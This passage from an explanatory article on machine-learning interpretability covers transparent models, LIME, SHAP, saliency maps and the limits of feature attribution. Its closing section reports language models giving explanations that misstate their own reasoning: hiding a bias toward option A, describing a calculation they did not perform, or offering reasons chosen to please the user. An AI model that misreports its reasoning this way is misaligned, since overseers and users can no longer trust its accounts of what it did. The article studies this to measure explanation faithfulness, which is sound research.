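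The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared transparent and black-box models that identified Portuguese students at risk of failing, and others that estimated house prices in an American county so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect. The two kinds of model had similar overall accuracy. The black boxes did better only on measures that fit the use, such as precision among the top 25%. If a school can tutor 100 of its 400 students, this is the share of the 100 students ranked at highest risk who would have failed. It matters more to the school than overall accuracy, which also counts students who were unlikely to get a tutor.

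Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the transparent models better. Participants had to predict a model's output for one student or house and name the feature that mattered most. They did no worse with black boxes, which also produced their best scores on both tasks. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top, even when another mattered more. A second user study, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, compared five algorithms on four datasets. It found that the trade-off was much less gradual than the usual chart suggests and varied with the situation.

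So a bank that accepts lower accuracy to use a decision tree can't assume that its loan officers will understand the tree. But these tasks don't measure every benefit of a readable model. An auditor with enough time can check every branch of a tree, which isn't possible with a large network however long the auditor has.

A readable model can mislead in other ways too. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, found that different algorithms for fitting GAMs can learn different things from the same data and sometimes give contradictory explanations. A plotted curve is faithful to its own model, but another GAM might have a curve with a different shape. Users may also not understand the features a model uses. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets.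 From the ten most useful features, they kept the five that people understood best. Accuracy stayed high, but they haven't yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations clearer.

### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes in most of these comparisons are no longer the best available. For years, the most accurate models for tabular data were usually gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Newer tabular foundation models are large neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of datasets, often artificial ones. A bank can give such a network its table of old loans and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training.

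*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares one of them, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, a leading gradient-boosting program. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Earlier findings that GAMs perform about as well as boosted trees therefore don't settle whether GAMs perform as well as the best current models.

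One response is to make part of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) starts from TabICL, a model that turns each case into 512 numbers and then uses a small neural network to predict from them. The paper replaces this network with a weighted average of the labels of past cases, giving more weight to cases with similar numbers. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and last defaulted, the predicted chance of default is 70%, and the bank can look up all three borrowers.

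The new version was almost as accurate, averaging 82.9% on 55 datasets with two classes, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model. But the weights were spread over many cases. By the paper's measure, the typical spread was equivalent to equal weights on 29% of the training data, so a bank with 10,000 old loans would have to look through about 2,900 borrowers to check one prediction. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the model to the five most similar cases, few enough for someone to read, accuracy fell to 81.3%.

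Even with five cases, the explanation is incomplete. A loan officer can see which past borrowers counted, but the network that measures similarity is still a black box, so the officer can't tell an applicant why she was compared with a particular defaulter. Some evidence suggests that the network's matches are sensible. On records of diabetes tests, the five nearest cases matched the patient especially closely on glucose and body mass index, which are known risk factors. With ordinary distances between the raw features, the five nearest cases did not match especially well on either, and predictions from them were 68.8% accurate, compared with 75.3% using the network.

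### Images and text

Transparent models sacrifice more accuracy on images, because a weight on a single pixel means little. The main alternative is a concept bottleneck model. One network looks at a photograph and estimates concepts that people have named, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and a second, simpler part predicts "cat" from those concepts alone. People can then read the reasons for the prediction, though the network that detects whiskers is usually as opaque as any other.

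These models usually lose accuracy, since a list of named concepts rarely includes everything useful for the prediction. Many newer versions add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that bypass the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel by switching it off and counting how many predictions stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy changed many of their predictions without it, even on a task where the concepts alone were sufficient.

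Debot and Marra then added a penalty for relying on the side channel. In one test, a model predicted whether celebrities in photographs were young. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, although the model's concepts already covered much of the task.

A harder task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identified the digits, so they contained enough information, but as with the currency rule, a weighted sum can't combine them properly. Models with a linear last step were accurate when the side channel supplied the missing combinations. Without that help, they were readable but very inaccurate. More flexible models could be accurate without the side channel, but most of them used a neural network for the last step, so people could read the concepts but couldn't see how the model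 combined them.

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported on small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The part of the network that handles a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network of similar quality, and people could follow it step by step. But the sparse networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing would have to accept a much weaker model. These are language models rather than classifiers, but the result suggests that readable networks for text are possible but still need far more computing than ordinary ones.

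### Accurate about the past

All these comparisons measure accuracy on past records, which can make a dangerous model look good. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that produced readable rules from the same data included a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

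Doctors could see why the rule fit the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low. The researchers decided against the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

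Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a GAM that included some pairs of features. On records of about 14,000 patients, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so its transparency did not make it less accurate. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but in this model the effect was a separate term in a sum, so doctors could find it and delete or correct it.

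That correction would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the old records, because the asthmatics in them really did die less often. Its benchmark score would fall, even though the correction makes the model safer to use. To find the problem, someone had to look at the asthma term and know how hospitals treat asthmatics. This supports Cherkassky and Dhar's view that interpretation takes knowledge of the field.

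*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules in a similar setting, kidney transplants. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted, and one reason is that kidneys deteriorate while coordinators offer them to one patient after another in a fixed order. Coordinators can depart from the order for a kidney that seems hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues built a system that predicts whether anyone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

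They assign a loss of 1 when a kidney is offered in order and no one accepts it in time, and a loss of 0.5 to an unnecessary departure from the order. If p is the probability that someone accepts in time, keeping to the order has an expected loss of 1 − p and departing from it has an expected loss of 0.5p. Keeping to the order is therefore better when p is above two thirds.

The system estimates p with two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. One pattern is that a kidney with a very poor donor score, scarring and damaged blood vessels has only about a 3% to 7% chance of early acceptance. Each model recommends an action only if the 99% confidence interval for its estimate lies entirely above or entirely below two thirds. If neither model recommends an action, or the two disagree, the system leaves the decision to a person. In the study, XGBoost,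 a black box made of boosted trees, made these decisions instead of a person.

| 21,574 test kidneys | XGBoost alone | Readable rules, with XGBoost for deferred kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by readable rules | 0% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Average cost | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| Discarded kidneys of reasonable quality that it flagged, out of 2,738 | 2,079 | 1,920 |

Before rounding, the readable system's accuracy was 0.014 lower than XGBoost's, and its average cost was 9.1% higher. Most of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys for which only one of the readable models made a recommendation. When both models agreed, which they did for 79% of kidneys, their accuracy was 0.849, compared with 0.853 for XGBoost. Pollack and colleagues call the loss from using interpretable models modest. The readable system still missed 159 usable kidneys that XGBoost would have flagged, though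 nobody knows how many of them would have reached a patient.

In return, people can check the system's reasons. Doctors would have to review 113 rules instead of thousands of separate decisions. Pollack and colleagues tried this with an AI agent that compared the rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concern kidneys with a sudden injury. Coordinators have found these hard to place, but recent studies suggest they often work well after a transplant. Like the asthma rule, these rules describe past practice correctly but may still be bad advice. Doctors have not yet confirmed the agent's suggestions.

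Developers can divide the work the same way elsewhere. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrids in which a readable model handles the simple cases and passes the complicated ones to a black box. Because the readable model also selects which cases to pass on, people can at least see why a case went to the black box. Passing on more cases makes the hybrid more accurate and less readable. The 6.5% of kidneys that the rules left undecided were harder than most for XGBoost too. Its accuracy on them was 0.704, and a coordinator who disagrees with one of its predictions has no rule to check.

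## How do post-hoc methods explain a prediction, and how faithful are they?

A coordinator who doubts XGBoost's prediction about a kidney can change an entry in the kidney's record, run the model again and compare the two predictions. Many post-hoc methods automate some version of this experiment. They differ in which changes they try and what they calculate from the results, so two methods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong.

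### A simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), imitates a classifier with a linear model that only has to be accurate near one input. It works in four steps:

1. Break the input into parts that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts removed, and run the classifier on each.
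3. Give each copy z the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Among linear models g that use at most K parts, look for the one with the smallest Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the classifier's output.

The weights in g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to an SVM that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The SVM classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

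The loan rule from earlier approves anyone with a guarantor, or with a high income and a clean record, so it refuses the applicant with a high income, a default and no guarantor. Three yes-or-no features have only eight combinations, so a simplified LIME can use all of them, and it can reverse features instead of removing them. If each reversal halves a copy's weight, the best linear model is

approval ≈ 0.15 + 0.78 × guarantor + 0.44 × clean record − 0.22 × low income

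where each term counts only if the copy differs from the applicant in that way. The two largest weights belong to the two changes that would reverse the refusal. But the model gives the applicant herself 0.15, when the true output is 0. It also penalises a low income, although the bank would refuse her at any income. The penalty comes from copies further away, in which the default is gone and income matters again.

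The explanation also depends on σ. With a smaller σ, the weights on the combinations fall more steeply, so the coefficient for low income shrinks towards zero and the other two approach 1. If all eight combinations are weighted equally, the guarantor counts three times as much as the clean record. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty like this one in training a LIME explanation. With more features, LIME samples the combinations at random, which adds another source of uncertainty.

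Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear model, though LIME can measure and report how well g fits the copies. Some behaviour also can't be explained by the presence or absence of parts. If a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image.

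### Sharing out the gap from the average

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. When they are used to explain a prediction, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between that prediction and the average one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning.

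Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The contribution of feature i, out of n, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

summed over all sets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output moves when i appears.

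Suppose the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The rule approves five of the eight possible applicants, so its average output is 5/8. Learning that the refused applicant has a high income raises the average to 3/4, a gain of 1/8. Learning about her default lowers it to 1/2, since only a guarantor could now get her approved, and learning that she has no guarantor lowers it to 0. The first row of the table records this order.

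| Order of revealing | Income | Default | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, default, guarantor | +1/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, guarantor, default | +1/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Default, income, guarantor | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Default, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Guarantor, income, default | +1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 |
| Guarantor, default, income | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+1/12** | **−7/24** | **−5/12** |

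The three values add up to −5/8, which is her output of 0 minus the average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME's 0.15 violates it. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with local accuracy and two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value can't fall. They also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. With three features, these weights are equal for all the partly revealed cases and force the line through both the average and the actual output.

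The values are unique only after someone chooses how the hidden features vary. If 5% of applicants have guarantors instead of half, the average output is 0.29, and the values become +0.12 for income, −0.37 for the default and −0.04 for the missing guarantor. The default is now the main reason for the refusal. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different populations, and lacking a guarantor hardly sets her apart if almost nobody has one.

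When features are correlated, the explanation also depends on how v varies the hidden features. Suppose a model outputs 1 for high incomes and 0 for low ones, half of applicants have high incomes, and only they pay high rents. For someone with a low income and a low rent, one version of v varies the hidden features independently of the known ones. It gives income −1/2 and rent 0, but it must run the model on low earners with high rents, who don't exist. The other version varies the hidden features as they vary among real people with the known values. It gives income and rent −1/4 each, although the model doesn't use rent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but most of their methods for computing it assume independence.

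### Gradients

A neural network's owner can also calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel of an image. A saliency map displays the result as a picture in which the brightest pixels are those the output is most sensitive to. Gradients from a single image are often noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over slightly altered copies of the image.

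A gradient can miss what a prediction depends on. If an applicant's score rises with income up to $60,000 and then levels off, someone who earns $100,000 gets a gradient of zero for income, even though income is the reason for the high score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline b, often a black image, to the actual input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

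The two-unit network from earlier, which predicts default when a borrower earns one currency and owes the other, is small enough to test these methods by hand. For a borrower whose salary and loan are both in euros, the gradient is −1 for each feature, because a slightly smaller euro share in either would raise the predicted risk. Integrated Gradients, with an all-dollar borrower as the baseline, gives both features 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between the baseline and the all-euro borrower, so the positive and negative slopes cancel. The Shapley values are −1/4 each if all four combinations are equally likely. All three calculations are correct, although their results differ.

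### Counterfactuals, rules and similar cases

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different. Their program searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

where y is the output the person wanted and d measures the distance from the original input. The program increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y.

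Which change counts as nearest depends on how each feature is scaled. The applicant whom the toy rule refused in the first section needs either just over $10,000 more in income or one fewer late payment. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's typical spread. If the spread is $15,000 for income and one for late payments, the extra income is the smaller change, at 0.67 against 1. If the spread for income is $8,000 instead, having one fewer late payment is the smaller change, at 1 against 1.25. For photographs, the search tends to return an adversarial example, with changes that nobody can see.

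Anchors are rules that predict when a classifier will give the same prediction as it gave for the input being explained. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy it, and its precision is the share of those that get the same prediction. For the refused applicant, "no guarantor" covers half of the eight combinations with a precision of 75%. "Default and no guarantor" covers a quarter, but its precision is 100%, which makes it a sufficient reason.

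Other methods explain a prediction by showing past cases, either those most similar to the input or those that most influenced the prediction. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate how removing one case from the training data would change the prediction.

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for altered inputs | What matters for inputs like this one? |
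| Shapley values | Outputs, and data to fill in hidden features | How did each feature move the output from the average? |
| Gradient map | The network's parameters | What would a tiny change to each feature do? |
| Integrated Gradients | The parameters and a baseline | How does each feature account for the difference from the baseline? |
| Counterfactual | Outputs, though gradients speed up the search | What would have had to be different? |
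| Anchor | Outputs and typical inputs | When will the prediction stay the same? |
| Similar or influential cases | Training data, often with the parameters | Which past cases lie behind this prediction? |

### Credit for a feature that made no difference

The refused applicant's high income has a Shapley value of +1/12, yet the bank would have refused her at any income. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider this a serious defect. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. Here the only such reason is her default and lack of a guarantor, so income is irrelevant. They found predictions for which irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values and relevant features have values of zero.

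The ranking can be wrong too. When only 5% of applicants have guarantors, the refused applicant's income (+0.12) outranks the missing guarantor (−0.04), even though the income is irrelevant and the missing guarantor is relevant. The problem also occurs when all inputs are equally likely, as Huang and Marques-Silva assume. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that with four or more features, an irrelevant one can have the largest value. Counterexamples also occur in published models. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible input to two published decision trees, one of them for diagnosing meningitis. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs to the meningitis tree and 16.8% of inputs to the other. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the counterexamples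 to models with continuous inputs and outputs.

For one patient in the meningitis tree, the absence of petechiae, small red spots on the skin, had a value of −0.14 although it was irrelevant. Living in a rural area and not vomiting were both relevant but had values of only 0.04. The tree also makes this patient's prediction for everyone who has the spots, so learning that a patient has none makes that prediction less likely on average. The absent spots were therefore evidence against the prediction, just as the applicant's high income was evidence against a refusal, even though this patient's other features were enough to determine the result.

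One could reply that the two measures answer different questions. A sufficient reason identifies what guaranteed the result, while a Shapley value measures how far each fact moved the output from its average, and a high income does improve an applicant's chances in general. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply and rejected it. If a decisive feature can get zero and an irrelevant one the largest value, they can't see what the numbers could mean that wouldn't mislead decision-makers. They also quote an influential 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko assured readers that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

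That assurance is true in a narrow sense. A feature gets a Shapley value of zero if learning it never changes the average output, whichever other features are known. Income doesn't meet that condition, because it decides the outcome for applicants with a clean record and no guarantor. The reply therefore successfully defends Shapley values as a measure of evidence. But few loan officers would read "+1/12 for income" that way, and anyone who reads the values as a list of what the decision depended on will sometimes be wrong.

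The critics have also proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function v, which produces a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. For example, if v(S) is 1 when S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, the default and the missing guarantor each get 1/2 and income gets nothing. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), from database research, also suggests alternatives based on a different v. The disadvantage is that this requires checking which sets are sufficient, which is coNP-complete for neural networks.

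Even the original values are hard to obtain. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP program's output with exact Shapley values, the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### Does a faithful explanation have to be the whole model?

Rudin's best-known objection to post-hoc explanations applies to all of these methods. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation matching everything the model computes would be the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model that imitates the black box agrees with it for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation and have no way of knowing it.

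This is a strong argument against global imitations. Dhar and Cherkassky's digit tree disagreed with the SVM it imitated on at least 5.25% of the test images, judging by their error rates. Even perfect agreement on outputs wouldn't prove that the reasons are the same. If rent were always the same share of income, an imitation that used only rent could match every output of a model that used only income. Rudin gave a real example of mistaking an imitation's reasons for the original model's. ProPublica's journalists approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on age in a nonlinear way that the approximation missed.

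The argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. The explanation "Your default and missing guarantor were enough for a refusal" is entirely true of the loan rule, although nobody could reconstruct the rule from it. A counterfactual is also easy to verify, since anyone with access to the model can submit the changed application. Like Rudin, Ribeiro and colleagues held that an explanation often can't be completely faithful without being the complete model, and they asked only for local fidelity, which means matching the model's behaviour near one input.

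But a faithful explanation can still be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful but useless. Post-hoc methods can therefore fail either by describing the model incorrectly or by giving a correct description from which users can infer nothing useful.

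### Maps that ignore the model

Saliency maps sometimes fail in the first way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by tampering with the network in two ways. One check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The other trains a network on images with random labels, so that it can't learn to recognise anything. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should look very different afterwards. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, and only two fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many methods' maps still showed a recognisable zero when a network trained on random labels was given a picture of a zero.

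Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Integrated Gradients may produce a similar effect because it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the background and the baseline are both black, that difference is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map shows the digit's shape whatever the network does. This misleads viewers who take the recognisable shape as a sign that the network works properly.

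*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the failures were partly due to the test images. If each picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it, before and after randomisation. The revised test combines several objects in one image, so that the relevant region differs from the rest. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation pass this test, although guided backpropagation had failed the original. Some methods therefore don't ignore the network altogether, but their maps may still be inaccurate, since a map can respond to changes in the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

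### When methods disagree

Practitioners rarely run such checks and more often compare several methods on one prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods conflict. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

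Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news stories, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words at the same rank. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001).

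Some of this conflict would remain even if every method were perfect. Under the toy loan rule, the score is twice the income in tens of thousands of dollars, minus three for each late payment. Suppose the average applicant earns $80,000 and has one late payment. An applicant with $40,000 and two late payments gets a gradient of +2 for income and −3 for late payments. Her Shapley values are 2 × (4 − 8) = −8 for income and −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 for late payments. The methods rank the features differently and give income opposite signs, even though the rule is transparent and both answers are right. The gradient shows that more income would raise her score, while the Shapley value shows that her income has lowered it compared with the average.

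This fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues found. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, consistently agreed with each other on the COMPAS data, as did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The conflicts were mostly between the two groups. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that the question of which method is correct is usually badly posed, and that researchers should report the baseline, the treatment of hidden features and the other choices behind each explanation. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in hidden features and handle interactions, then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

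Other papers warn against generalising from one combination of method, model and dataset. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) notes that rankings of methods change with the model and the dataset, and argues that anyone who calls an explanation stable should name both the method and the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that trees and linear models that classify people identically can still get different explanations, so the advice a refused applicant receives may depend on which kind of model the bank chose. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model, as with Dhar and Cherkassky's two trees.

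These distinctions are of little use to practitioners who don't know about them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They favoured SHAP most, choosing it in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it. A bank that can pick its own method could also choose whichever one gives the most flattering explanation.

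### What can a user infer from an explanation?

A refused applicant may care about whether a slightly higher income would help, not about the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using the sign of income's Shapley value to answer that question can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output and its average, which is the same property as local accuracy. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the value it would have if its own function were the whole model.

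Suppose a network estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from income alone, and gives her 30% when the average is 50%. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so income's attribution must be −20 points. It is the same whether the estimate rises or falls with income near hers, so it doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would help her. The same problem arises with more features when the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

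To state the result in general, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who looks at the values and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". The sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of a correct decision when each hypothesis is true. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the explanation and flips a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit. The proof requires continuous features and a family of models that can combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bends further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

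Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether explanation methods could predict if increasing a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular datasets, but on image pixels every method performed close to chance.

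People use SHAP to infer how a prediction would change if a feature changed, though it was never meant to measure such slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. They suggest deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether more income would help an applicant, a bank can run the model on the same application with 20 slightly different incomes.

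*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead assigns values to groups of features. It proves that values for single features can fail even for very simple functions, and that group values can succeed. The currency rule, for example, depends on whether salary and loan match, which is a fact about the pair.

The most general result so far is by Günther and colleagues (revised November 2026). They consider a user who knows a model's family and its prediction for one person. They call an explanation informative if it also rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other, randomly chosen people. The common methods often fail to meet even this low standard.

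| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |

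The proofs rely on the flexibility of complex models. A differentiable function can have any slope at the applicant's exact position and return to its previous values a tiny distance away, so the slope gives no information about anyone else. Similarly, if an anchor is 95% precise, a deep enough tree can place the exceptions anywhere, including on all the people a user might ask about. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the results hold for any finite number of them. SHAP fails even for generalized additive models if their curves can have unlimited steps, although it exactly recovers each curve's contribution to the prediction being explained.

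Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. This is close to Rudin's conclusion, but their argument applies even to explanations that are perfectly true. They accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging. For example, the word "Posting" was a useful clue because Ribeiro and colleagues could confirm the problem in the training data, which a court or a patient usually can't do.

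These theorems concern only what a user can infer with certainty. Real networks are rarely as jagged as the proofs allow, and a user with good evidence that a model is smooth can infer more from a gradient. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend adding information about stability to explanations. The explanations that are informative without this addition contain a guarantee. A perfect anchor guarantees the prediction for everyone it covers, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would reverse the decision. For neural networks, these explanations are also the hardest to compute, as the complexity results showed.

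### Reasons that language models give

A language model can classify text, for example by labelling a film review as negative, and then explain its label in plain English. Users can get this explanation without special software or access to the model's parameters. But the explanation is just more text from the same model, and the process that produced it may differ from the one that produced the label.

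In March 2025, Anthropic traced how a model did addition and found that the model's own explanation didn't match its computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The trace showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards answering A, but they gave other reasons for their answers and didn't mention the pattern.

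*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that models may offer reasons because they sound good or please the user. It also questions the usual tests of faithfulness. A language model can give different labels and reasons when it receives the same input twice, so random variation may look like unfaithfulness in a test that compares separate runs.

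Two tests from 2026 are more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a label by editing the text in a way they said would change it, and the researchers checked whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the larger models' edits stayed close to the original text. But a model can pass this test without insight into its own workings. Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a film review would change the label from almost any competent classifier, so part of the improvement may reflect a better understanding of film reviews.

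*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether seeing a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answers to related questions. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations removed about a third of the errors the second model made without them. The conclusion was the same when the second model read the first one's step-by-step reasoning instead of an explanation written for users.

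The two studies disagree about how model size affects faithfulness. In the prediction test, the weakest models gave the least faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not reliably better, and more reasoning helped little. Earlier studies also conflict. One found that faithfulness improves with size, another found mixed results, and a third found that it gets worse. Each study measures faithfulness differently, so the results may all be correct for the measures used, just as gradients and Shapley values can both correctly explain the same loan decision.

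## When is a post-hoc explanation needed?

Post-hoc explanations take time to compute and read, and some mislead, so few people would want one for every prediction. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two situations in which nobody needs an explanation. In one, a wrong output has no serious consequences. In the other, people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. The paper's examples are choosing advertisements, sorting mail by postal code and preventing aircraft collisions. A badly chosen advertisement does little harm. A pilot with seconds to react to a possible collision couldn't read an explanation, but a collision would be a disaster, so a system that prevents collisions can qualify only by being well tested.

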